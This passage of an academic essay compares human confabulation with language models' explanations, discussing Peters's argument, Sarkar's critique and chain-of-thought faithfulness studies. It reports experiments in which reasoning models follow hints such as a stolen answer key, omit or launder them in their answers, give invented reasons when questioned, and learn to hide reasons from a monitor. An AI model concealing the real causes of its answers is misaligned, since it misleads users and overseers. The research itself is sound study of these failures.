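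Strijbos and de Bruin illustrate upward self-regulation with a thought experiment. Josephine chooses the far-right pair because of its position but says she liked the knitting pattern. From then on she buys only that pattern and recommends it to her friends. When she hears what really caused her first choice, she says that she had never thought about knitting patterns before the survey, but that this one stayed with her. In 2015, Strijbos and de Bruin suggested that she might have been right about her preference all along, though on the wrong evidence. In 2019 they were more careful, and distinguished the backward accuracy of her explanation from its forward effect. Her original explanation was false and her later purchases do not make it true, but when she says in later years that she likes the pattern, she deserves to be believed. Because Josephine is invented, the example shows only that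 a confabulated reason could shape later choices in this way.

Their interest in self-regulation began with patients. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, give reasons that don't fit their past and that they can't live up to afterwards. They don't keep a diary or ask others to help them remember, because they don't realise that they need to. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described a 76-year-old woman whose left side was paralysed after a stroke. She was lucid on most topics, but she said that both her hands were equally strong. When he asked her to point with her left hand, she did nothing, and when he asked why, she said she hadn't wanted to.

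Strijbos and de Bruin think the main thing that sets such patients apart is their inability to respond to the mismatch, and they propose counting this inability as part of confabulation itself. That stretches the word, since someone can invent a reason for a past action and then act in keeping with it. The proposal also classes the shoppers as healthy only if they would adjust when shown the evidence, which nobody checked.

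### The argument against equal opacity

Peters (2022) brought mindshaping into the debate about AI, as a reply to the equal opacity argument. The reply runs roughly as follows:

1. People often misidentify what caused their decisions, and programs that explain automated decisions often make the same mistake.
2. When a person gives a reason for a decision, she commits herself to thinking and acting as someone with that reason would, and others will criticise her if she doesn't.
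3. People mostly live up to these commitments.
4. So a reason that played no part in one decision can become a real cause of later ones, and the explanation then predicts those later decisions better.
5. A program that explains automated decisions has no influence on the system that makes them, so a mistaken explanation stays mistaken until a person corrects it.
6. Human decisions are therefore sometimes more transparent than automated ones, because the stated reasons are a better guide to what the decision-maker will do.

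Peters draws a modest conclusion, allowing that automated systems may be more accurate, or even more transparent, overall. Peters attributes to Zerilli and colleagues and to the philosopher Cameron Buckner the claim that people never do better than machines. One kind of case in which people do better is enough to refute that claim, but not the view that people and machines do about equally well on average.

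To support the fifth premise, Peters argues that feedback would defeat the purpose of the system. Companies use complicated systems because they are accurate. If a system had to follow its simple explanation, it would become as simple as the explanation and lose that accuracy, and the company could use the explanation alone to make decisions.

The step from the second premise to the third needs support. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (Bilgrami, 2006) contrasts commitments with dispositions such as urges and tendencies. A person can fail to live up to a commitment, even frequently. The recruiter may owe it to everyone to go by experience next time and still pick the first name on the list.

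### Age, ethnicity and a forecast of crime

Peters's main example is software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The software relies on ethnicity, but a second program explains its forecasts by citing age. Because of the correlation, someone who trusts this explanation will often predict the forecasts correctly, but will keep getting some wrong. A human official who made the same decisions and gave the same false reason might start basing decisions on age.

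In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half are young, and ethnic group A includes 80 of the young people and 20 of the older ones. The software flags everyone in group A as likely to reoffend. An official at first does the same but says that she goes by age. She might then actually switch to age, or, as Peters allows, she might let age "merge" with her old habit, so that she flags only people who are both young and in group A.

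| Invented figures | Number of people | Software flags | Official who switches to age | Official who merges the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, in group A | 80 | yes | yes | yes |
| Young, not in group A | 20 | no | yes | no |
| Older, in group A | 20 | yes | no | no |
| Older, not in group A | 80 | no | no | no |
| **Cases that "young people get flagged" predicts correctly** | | **160 of 200** | **200 of 200** | **180 of 200** |

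Both versions of the official become more predictable than the software, as Peters says they would. But the official in the last column is troubling because her explanation still hides the discrimination, even though it predicts her decisions better. Age is now a real cause of her decisions, and her explanation is right in 90% of cases instead of 80%. Yet all 80 people she flags belong to group A, and she flags none of the young people outside it.

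Even the official who switches completely does nothing for the people she has already flagged, who were wrongly told that their age was the reason.

### What the silence of colleagues shows

Peters supports the third premise partly with an observation about everyday life. If a recruiter rejected one applicant for lack of experience and then made decisions that conflicted with that reason, people who knew would criticise her. Such criticism is fairly rare, so Peters infers that people mostly act in line with the reasons they give. Doing so also requires knowing one's own dispositions well, which suggests that people are not routinely wrong about what motivates them.

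This inference is unsound when inconsistency is hard to spot. Suppose one recruiter departs from her stated reason in 3 decisions out of 100, and her colleagues notice and complain about half of these departures. A second recruiter departs from hers in 30 decisions out of 100, but her colleagues notice and complain about only one in twenty. Both receive an average of 1.5 complaints per 100 decisions, though the second is inconsistent ten times as often.

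Hiring looks more like the second case. Bortolotti cites a large body of evidence that gender, ethnic background and weight affect who gets a job, and notes that discovering these influences takes systematic research. Colleagues who hear the director praise Tim's experience may never see Arya's CV. A recruiter can also avoid contradicting herself by giving different respectable reasons, such as experience for one candidate and confidence for the next.

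De Bruin and Strijbos also say that we let others save face as long as their answers are not too far off, and they leave open how critical people are of each other's stated reasons. McGeer, however, calls blaming people for hypocrisy "ubiquitous" and adds that we are often hypocrites ourselves. In her account, criticism keeps people consistent, so it has to be common, whereas Peters infers reliability from its rarity. Both could be right if the prospect of criticism alone kept most people consistent, but a low number of complaints would not show that it did.

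People criticise inconsistency, which does support the second premise because it shows that they treat stated reasons as commitments. The third premise needs evidence of what people do after giving a reason. Peters cites experiments in which people who had defended a swapped choice later stuck to it. These experiments, which a later section examines, are much stronger evidence than the silence of colleagues. Peters also expects self-regulation to work best where others check decisions closely, as in medicine and the courts, which is more plausible than the general claim. Peters knows of no study that has directly compared how well people's explanations and AI explanations predict later decisions.

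### Can you live up to a reason if you don't know what moves you?

The philosopher Robin Scaife (2014) argues that people cannot tell from the inside whether they are confabulating, so they cannot be certain why they acted if they rely only on their own point of view. Johansson and colleagues checked response times, pauses, laughter and word choice, among other things, in their choice-blindness experiments, and found no sign that people were less confident when explaining a choice they had not made. Scaife compares doubt about one's own reasons with the philosophical worry that one might be a brain in a vat, though there is plenty of evidence that people confabulate and none that anyone is a brain in a vat.

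De Bruin and Strijbos reply that a person's authority depends less on whether her story is true than on whether she can make it true. Others can help her do this by pointing out what she has missed.

That answers Scaife only in part. De Bruin and Strijbos themselves say that living up to one's avowals takes a deep knowledge of what causes one's behavior. A recruiter who is convinced that she went by experience has no reason to have the CVs shuffled, so her mistake about her last decision leaves the same influence free to affect her next one. A colleague who only hears her reasons can't help either, so she needs someone who has looked at the lists.

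Bortolotti is less worried about confabulation. She argues that shoppers who are wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings still know which pair they chose, and that their choices are "sincerely reported and genuinely endorsed", which is all that self-knowledge requires. She imagines three shoppers who all say that they chose the brightest pair. One of them, Sylvia, is not confabulating, because she believed that her pair was the brightest and chose it for that reason. Another, Roberto, chose his because of its position and confabulated when he explained his choice, since only then did he come to believe that it was the brightest.

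De Bruin and Strijbos object that nobody could tell Sylvia from Roberto. The two differ in when they formed the belief, and asking them would not help, because the experiments call such testimony into question. De Bruin and Strijbos also mention a more radical possibility, from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, that the shoppers confabulate the judgement as well as its cause. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), a post for the National Humanities Center, Carruthers argues that we learn our own thoughts by interpretation, as we learn other people's, but with some extra evidence, such as inner speech. This view would weaken Bortolotti's appeal to sincerity but not the case for forward effects, because an interpretation of oneself can influence what one does next even if it was wrong to begin with.

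They also object that sincerity may be enough when someone explains a choice of stockings, but not on weightier matters. If someone says that discrimination is wrong or that she loves her children equally, people look at how she behaves before they believe her. Bortolotti could accept this, since she is defending self-knowledge and they are discussing authority. But authority is what matters to the rejected applicant, and the recruiter could be sincere and still not act on what she said.

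### Commitments without anyone to blame

In McGeer's account, other people do much to keep a speaker's actions in line with her explanations. When they complain, she explains herself, apologises or changes her ways. Nobody can hold a language model to account in this way, which may mean that it cannot make commitments at all.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a language model cannot make assertions. They say an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. In their view, models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. If they are right, a model that writes "I chose her for her experience" has not avowed anything, since an avowal is a kind of assertion.

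Williams and Bayne are less sure. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), they find weighty considerations on both sides and settle on a middle category, calling chatbots "proto-assertors".

Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can make assertions through an AI system, as an employer might when its software tells an applicant that she lacks experience. She could then hold the employer to that reason, and the employer could have the software changed. Löhr (2025) objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the commitments people take on in speaking belong to the speaker, so nobody else can take them on for the chatbot. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we must broaden our notion of responsibility. An employer who answers for the software may still be enough for the applicant, because she mainly wants the next decision to follow the stated reason.

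These arguments bear on whether a model can make a commitment, but not on whether its explanations affect what it does next. A shopping list affects what people buy without committing them to anything. People may act on their words because they could be blamed if they didn't, while something different could make a model's later answers follow its earlier ones. And a recruiter may keep ignoring her own stated reasons even though everyone could blame her for it.

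The possibility of blame affects how much people trust an explanation. Peters observes that patients accept a GP's reasons for a prescription partly because they assume she will keep acting on those reasons. They may extend the same trust to a machine that talks like a GP, though nothing makes the machine act on the reasons it gives. Peters would therefore tell people that the machine's explanation has no influence on the system, but recognises that this could put them off highly accurate systems.

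### One network instead of two programs

Peters's main example of an explanation program is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works without access to the inside of the decision-making system. It makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the system's behaviour around that one case. From the formula it produces a short list of factors, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". LIME never sends anything back to the system it explains. Peters states that the explainers in the argument are causally inert "by assumption".

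A language model does not fit this assumption, because the same network makes the decision and writes the explanation. It bases each word on all the text so far, so if its explanation of the first hiring decision is still in the conversation when the next pair of CVs arrives, that explanation is part of the input to the second decision. Peters's reason for keeping the explainer out of the decisions also doesn't apply, since no second, simpler program would take control of the system.

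Another of Peters's contrasts is less clear for language models. Peters argues that even an expert's hunches can have good reasons behind them, because people turn the rules they learned in training into habits, though Peters admits that they absorb stereotypes in the same way. A machine-learning system, by contrast, finds its own correlations in data. But language models learn from text in which people give and criticise reasons, and developers then adjust them using human ratings. A model's habits therefore have a partly social origin too, though this doesn't show that it has absorbed professional standards as a doctor does.

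The fifth premise needs separate evidence for language models. An explanation that stays in the conversation can influence the model's next decision, but it may have no effect, or it may change the decision without making it more consistent with the stated reason. An effect within one conversation also doesn't show that anything lasts beyond it. The recruiter can remember next week that she said "experience", but a model that starts a new conversation without the old text has only its network, which the earlier conversation did not change.

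## The view that a model's omissions are a different kind of failure

So far, both sides have treated a bad explanation as a mistake the model makes about itself, like the recruiter's. Some critics think "confabulation" is the wrong word, for two opposite reasons. One is that the model isn't reporting on itself at all, so it can't be mistaken about itself. The other is that the model sometimes registers what drove its answer and leaves it out anyway, which looks more like concealment.

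### An explanation as more text

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues for the first view roughly as follows:

1. A model produces an answer, and a user asks it to explain.
2. The model writes the explanation as it writes anything else, predicting one word after another to suit the request. Writing it is "simply another execution of the language model".
3. A real explanation would draw on facts about how the model produced the answer, such as the training data, the parameters or the internal activity involved.
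4. The model has no access to those facts while it writes.
5. So it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them, "accurately or otherwise".

Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but that the explanation still has no basis in the model's mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they claim to explain. To show the danger, Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and got the reply that they were.

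Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, repeat the argument but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. This weaker conclusion is easier to defend because the fourth premise is too strong. Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer writes an explanation, it uses internal values computed for earlier parts of the conversation, including its answer. Those values may therefore contain some trace of how it produced the answer, but only experiments can show whether it uses that trace. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a limited and highly unreliable ability of this kind, whereas *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a negative result.

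The third premise also requires too much, since a rejected applicant only needs to hear about the list order. Both CVs are still in the conversation in their original order, so the model could identify a possible order effect on the same grounds as an outsider.

### Working oneself out from the outside

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They discuss two examples from Google's Gemini models, one that fails this test and one that passes.

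In the first, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its account included brainstorming, picturing the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, and they attributed the whole account to mimicry of human writers' reports.

In the second, they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model can't look up the setting, but the setting affected the text it has already written. At a low temperature, the model noted that its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. At a high temperature, it gave a muddled and wrong answer. The example shows that a model can sometimes infer a fact about itself from its own output, but not that it does so reliably.

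An attentive reader could have worked out the temperature in the same way. Some theories hold that people learn about their own minds by inference too. Carruthers thinks that we have no direct access to our own judgements and decisions, and that we interpret our behaviour and inner speech so fast that the conclusions seem like direct knowledge.

If Carruthers is right, Sarkar's argument also rules out self-explanation in people. The recruiter has no access to the process behind her choice either, and she puts her explanation together afterwards, much as she would explain a colleague's choice. By Sarkar's reasoning, that isn't a self-explanation. Sarkar grants part of this, noting that people rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms when they explain what they did, and that their explanations usually serve their purpose anyway. But then a lack of access to the mechanism can't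 be what sets models apart.

Sarkar could answer that the recruiter has more evidence than an outsider, because she may remember that her attention was flagging by the second CV. A chatbot of 2024 usually had only the conversation. Reasoning models, however, think at length before they answer, which gives them something like inner speech to interpret. On this point, people and models differ in how much evidence they have about themselves, and the difference is shrinking.

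### Can a system without beliefs be sincere?

Another possible difference is that the recruiter believes her own story. Being sincere means saying what one believes, so if a language model has no beliefs, it can't be sincerely mistaken. Sarkar comes close to this objection by calling models' explanations "simulacra of justification", and thinks that even the term "rationalisation" implies too much reflection. Comșa and Shanahan similarly interpret the elephant story as role play. If they are right, the model is no more lying or confabulating than an actor who announces on stage that he has murdered the king.

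Whether models have beliefs is disputed. On Dennett's intentional stance, which Zerilli and colleagues relied on, it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to something if doing so predicts its behaviour well. By that test, the answer could differ from one explanation to another. Suppose the screening model says it chooses by experience, and also predicts that it will choose the more experienced candidate from new pairs of CVs, whichever CV comes first. If it kept predicting this however the question was worded, it would be behaving like something with a false belief about itself. If its predictions changed with every rewording, there would be little reason to credit it with any belief on the matter.

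The objection is also a problem for the second view, because a system without beliefs has nothing to conceal. But the objection concerns only which word to use. List order would still have decided the outcome, and the model would still have left that out of its explanation, so omission parity is unaffected.

### What models write before they answer

If a reasoning model mentions a hint in its thinking but not in the answer that the user sees, it is hard to maintain that the model had no access to the hint. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without help and then once with each of six hints. All six pointed to the same wrong answer, say C:

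- A Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
- The model itself chose C in an earlier conversation.
- The wrong answer comes first in a reordered list of options.
- Tags in the question give C as the answer key.
- The automated grader expects C.
- Someone found out, through unauthorised access to the answer key, that the answer is C.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) analyzed the 10,506 responses from these runs in which a model gave the hinted answer. Young used an automated keyword search to check the thinking and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Such words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of responses, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

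| Share of responses with words connected to the hint | In the thinking | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The type of hint also affected how open models were. They were most open about the professor, whom they mentioned in both texts in 58.8% of cases. They mentioned the hint only in the thinking in 72.2% of cases when it was their own supposed earlier answer, and in 62.7% when it was the stolen answer key.

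GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did not mention a hint in any of its 819 visible answers. But Young had instructed every model to think step by step and then give its final answer "as a single letter", which leaves no room to mention a hint. A model that wrote only "B" was following instructions, not hiding its reasons. Young reports that bare letters make up most of the omissions in the models with the widest gaps. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 may differ mainly in how literally they took the instruction.

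The word search probably exaggerates the gap as well. Its lists include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking than in a short answer. Chance matches can't explain the whole gap for GPT-OSS-120B, though. Young also used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to assess the thinking, and it classified GPT-OSS-120B as having relied on the hint in 84.9% of the cases it assessed.

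### Ignorance, editing or concealment

The cases in which the model did write an explanation are more informative. Young examined more than 60 responses closely. In one, about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking included the point that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported option B. The model then gave the hinted answer, D, with a justification that appears nowhere in its thinking: diabetics pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals that encrust a catheter.

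Step-3.5-Flash gave the same answer and attributed it to "the provided answer key", without mentioning the unauthorised access. Young calls this laundering, although a user would at least learn that the answer came from a key. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its thinking that it would not "explicitly state 'D is false'" in its final reasoning, "to avoid confusion". Young takes this as direct evidence of planned suppression, but the model planned to leave out its own verdict on D, not the hint.

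Ignorance is a poor explanation for such cases. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and wrote "I'll go with C". The cause of its answer was already in its reasoning when it answered. Similarly, nobody would call the recruiter's rejection letter about experience a confabulation if she had first written "too tired for the second one, take the first" in her notebook.

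She might still not have meant to deceive anyone. Young distinguishes filtering, which is deliberate omission, from reformulating, which is writing a polished answer that naturally leaves out how the model reached it. Young hypothesizes that training causes the gap. Developers mostly reward these models for correct final answers, so the models learn to use whatever helps in their thinking and then present a clean result. A model that reformulates resembles Bortolotti's company director, if we take her to hear "why him?" as a request for a justification.

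One way to tell editing from concealment is to ask directly, since someone who left out a detail for tidiness should supply it on request. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this with three models after planting the cause of the omission themselves. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a reason to leave him out into the model's thinking, as if the model had written it. The reason was either extreme (Einstein was a human, and "I hate human") or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name).

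Across 50 such questions, the models normally included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With a planted reason, the rate fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing and counted how often they gave the planted reason as their own.

| Gave the planted reason when asked | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
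|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models often gave unrelated reasons instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. (Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question even after lists that still included the item. If so, the rates are somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which resisted the planted reasons most.)

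The models can't have left out the missing detail just to keep their answers tidy, because the question asked for exactly that detail. They could also access the planted text at least sometimes, since one of the honest answers described the offending instruction in the model's "private" thinking. Hao and colleagues conclude that models conceal the influence. They also found strong internal activity of the kinds associated with sycophancy and deception while the models were making up other reasons.

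However, Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts much the same pattern even if the model conceals nothing. A model that guesses at plausible causes will sometimes name a plausible planted reason but almost never a hateful one. For example, one planted reason for leaving out Coca-Cola was that its marketing had links to unhealthy sugar consumption, which a model could easily guess. To separate guessing from disclosure, an experimenter could show models lists that omit Coca-Cola for no stated reason and count how often they still cite sugar.

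Hao and colleagues also tried putting the same instruction elsewhere. The model attributed the omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's message, and treated it as its own decision when the instruction was in its thinking. Carruthers thinks people learn their reasons by interpreting their inner speech. A system that did this would behave as the model did, because it would accept whatever it found in its inner speech as its own.

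### Mentioning a hint without recognising its influence

A model can also mention a hint without identifying its effect on the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs but rarely cited them as reasons. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, describes a common case in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, announces a careful analysis, and says that it "also" arrives at B. A word search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but the model presents its conclusion as independent even though it chose a different answer without the suggestion.

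Young ran two automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had apparently changed the answer. The first searched the thinking for telltale phrases, passed the cases without a match to a panel of three models, and classified 82.6% of all the cases as acknowledging the hint. The second, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it, and classified 69.7% as acknowledging it.

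The gap between the two classifiers widens from 12.9 points to 43.4 for the professor hint. Of 2,034 such cases, the first classifier classified 883 as acknowledgements when Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in only 2. The choice of classifier can also change which model looks most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one classifier and seventh under the other. No human readers checked the cases, so there is no independent standard for judging which classifier is right.

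The 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B should not be treated as the share of cases in which it knew why it was answering as it did. For the professor hint alone, Sonnet classified the model's reasoning as dependent on the hint in only 45.6% of cases. Some of the 883 disputed cases may involve no influence at all, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this problem for tests of faithfulness in general.

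Even when a model writes "I'll defer to the professor" in its thinking, that doesn't prove it has access to the cause of its answer. Young points out that the thinking is a second text the model generates, and that it doesn't directly record the computation. A model could write such a sentence because people often write similar ones after an expert has advised them. The sentence would then name the right cause by luck, which Bortolotti accepts can happen in confabulation.

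### Which cases are confabulation?

A confabulator can be aware of the thing that influenced her without having access to its influence. She explains her behavior anyway, with no intent to deceive. The shoppers, for example, could see which stockings were on the right but didn't know that the position had affected their choice.

| Case | Lacks access to the influence? | Gives an explanation? | Confabulation? |
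|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku describes how it adds | Apparently | Yes | Yes, if a model can be sincere |
| Gemini describes writing its poem | Apparently | Yes | Yes, if a model can be sincere |
| A model mentions the professor but claims to have reached the answer independently | Unclear | Yes | Possibly |
| A model mentions the hint in neither text | Unclear | Only if it writes more than a letter | Possibly |
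| A model says in its thinking that it is following the hint, then answers with one letter | Probably not | No | No |
| A model says in its thinking that it is following the hint, then gives the user an invented reason | Probably not | Yes | Probably not; concealment or editing fits better |

Haiku's addition is the clearest case because nothing in the conversation recorded the lookup. Anyone who accepts the no-belief objection will reject even this case and can call the explanation unfaithful instead.

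The last case is not confabulation, but it also occurs in people. For example, a recruiter might knowingly reject an applicant because of her religion and tell her that she lacked experience. The second view therefore shows that the shoppers are the wrong comparison for some of the models' omissions, but not that those omissions have no human counterpart.

Turpin and colleagues' older models wrote no separate thinking, so they could have failed to mention the suggested answer either because they didn't detect its influence or because they detected it and left it out. With a newer screening model, an employer could learn more by reading what it writes before it answers. If it has written "the first one will do", its later explanation about experience is probably not a confabulation. If its thinking is also all about experience, it may be in the same position as the recruiter, or it may have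 learned to leave its other reasons out of its thinking, like the model that Baker and colleagues trained against a monitor.

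## Whether the human and model experiments measure the same thing

The experiments behind omission parity have different designs. The stocking shoppers each saw the row in one order and were asked about their choice afterwards, whereas GPT-3.5 answered the same questions with and without the cue and was not interviewed afterwards. The design affects how often an explanation mentions the cue, even when people and models have equal self-knowledge.

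### Finding out whom the cue influenced

Turpin and colleagues could put the same question to a model with and without the suggested answer. If the answer changed, the suggestion was probably the cause, and they could read the model's explanation of that answer. Experimenters can rarely do this with people. A student who has memorised "ocean-moon" can't unlearn it and name a detergent again, so Nisbett and Wilson compared students who had learned the pair with students who hadn't.

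A verbalisation rate is a share of the answers that the cue changed. Suppose 20 of 100 students say "Tide", 10 of them because of the word pair, and every student knows exactly what influenced their answer. Ten will mention the pair. Dividing by all 20 gives a rate of 50% instead of the correct 100%. Nisbett and Wilson avoided this mistake by comparing totals, but that comparison couldn't show whether the students who claimed an influence were the ones the pair had influenced.

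The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that an effect on a group does not show which individuals are wrong about themselves. This is a good objection to claims about a single student, but a much weaker one to claims about the group. If all 20 students had denied any influence, at least 10 of them would have been wrong, even though we couldn't tell which. The number could be higher, because the cue may have put other students off Tide and the totals show only the net effect. Similarly, some of the shoppers must have left position out of their explanations.

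Rerunning a model has a similar problem, because models usually choose words partly at random and may change an answer for no reason. Suppose a model switches to a certain wrong answer on 30 of 1,000 questions when asked again, and on 150 when a hint recommends that answer. A fifth of the 150 changes would have happened anyway, so a perfectly candid model would attribute only 80% of them to the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, removed most of this randomness from their main tests by making the model always choose the most likely next word. Even then, an irrelevant extra sentence might change a close decision, so a careful experimenter would also test a neutral sentence of the same length.

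The rates also describe different things. DeepSeek-R1's 39% is a share of one system's answers to many questions, whereas Maier's "slightly less than a third" is a share of people. Because each person solved only one problem, we can't tell whether about a third of people always notice a hint or everyone notices about a third of the time.

### Before the answer and after it

The recruiter was asked to explain her choice, whereas a model writing a chain of thought is solving a problem and hasn't been asked what is influencing it. Leaving out the cue is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance in a chain of thought than in an interview. The wording of the question also affects the result. The word-pair students' rate of acknowledging the cue would be near zero when they were asked why they had given an answer and near a third when they were asked about the pairs directly, even though their knowledge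 was the same.

A chain of thought is more like a person thinking aloud while she chooses than like the shoppers' interview. The interview is more like questioning the model afterwards, as in Hao and colleagues' test with the planted reasons.

A chain of thought can come before an answer without influencing it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If a model with ten sentences of reasoning answers B after the third and at every later cut, the last seven sentences probably only justified a conclusion it had already reached. They would then resemble the recruiter's justification, except that they came before the stated answer. Reasoning that passes the test may still be unfaithful, because it can influence an answer and still misdescribe what produced it.

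*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations given after the answer, and scored them by the model's behaviour instead of by what the explanations mention. Ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families judged whether a film review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to flip its own answer by changing the text as little as possible, and the researchers fed the edited text back to it to check. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

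Someone could also ask the recruiter what she would have to change in the CVs to choose the other candidate. If she adds five years of experience to the second CV and still picks the first, her explanation has failed. But success would not prove much self-knowledge. Changing "dreadful" to "delightful" in a film review would change almost any reader's verdict, so a model can pass the test just by understanding reviews. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits looked more like those human annotators would have chosen, but they changed the models' answers less reliably.

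### How well people know what they weigh

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would misreport. Recent work on more ordinary choices suggests that people know themselves much better. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. Afterwards participants reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices.

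The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, only three of them said 0.80, and none went higher. (About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.)

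Because each person made 100 choices, the researchers could estimate what influenced that person's choices, which largely answers Smith and Miller's objection. They also fitted several possible decision methods. Morris and colleagues criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, when only 40% of their own participants did. If a researcher fits the wrong formula to someone's choices, that person's accurate report can look like an error.

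They also tested Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves by guessing at plausible causes, as an outsider would. Each new participant saw all of one earlier participant's choices and tried to work out the weights behind them, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers knew something that an outsider with the same evidence and general knowledge did not, and guessing alone does not explain what people report about choices of this kind.

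These results don't show that the shoppers in the stocking study explained their choices correctly. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people consciously consider when they rent a home, and had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The list of nine attributes did not include which home appeared on the left. A recruiter could report her weights for experience, skills and references perfectly, scoring a correlation of 1, and still not mention that she favored the first candidate because of the list order. The study of homes tested whether people know their reasons, while the study of stockings tested whether they notice a biasing feature, which is a different ability.

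People might notice more of what influences them if someone helped them look. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) compares failures of self-knowledge with a famous experiment in which people absorbed in a task miss a gorilla walking through the scene. He suggests that people could notice many of their mental processes if they attended to them, though he admits that the evidence is mostly indirect. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported in 2013 that people detected more swapped choices after guided interviews about how they had chosen. If inattention explains some omissions, a low human verbalisation rate partly reflects how little help the experimenter gave. Confabulation would also be harder to define, since a shopper who could have noticed the effect of an item's position did not lack access to it in the way that a patient with memory damage lacks access to the past.

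### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava raise a similar doubt about models. They argue that a chain of thought is a short summary of a computation spread across a large network, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

The reason a model does give may have affected its answer, as with the applicant's debt in the loan test. A verbalisation rate doesn't distinguish such an explanation from one whose stated reason had no effect.

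Zaman and Srivastava planted three kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Two of them, a Stanford professor's opinion and metadata tags that give the answer, resemble hints in Young's tests. In the third, black squares mark the correct option in worked examples at the start of the prompt, then mark the suggested option in the real question.

In three small models, at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers failed to mention the hint, and nearly all failed to when the hint was metadata or a black square. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning with three dots. For one model with the black-square hint, the answer changed in up to 60% of the cases that count as unfaithful under the usual test. In those cases the reasoning affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

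To find out whether the models could mention the hint if they had more chances, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question. Of the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* mentioned the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* responses drawn from those *n* mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With the professor hint, one model, gemma-3-4b-it, came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made almost no difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor is incompleteness, because a model that never registered the hint wouldn't mention it however often it tried.

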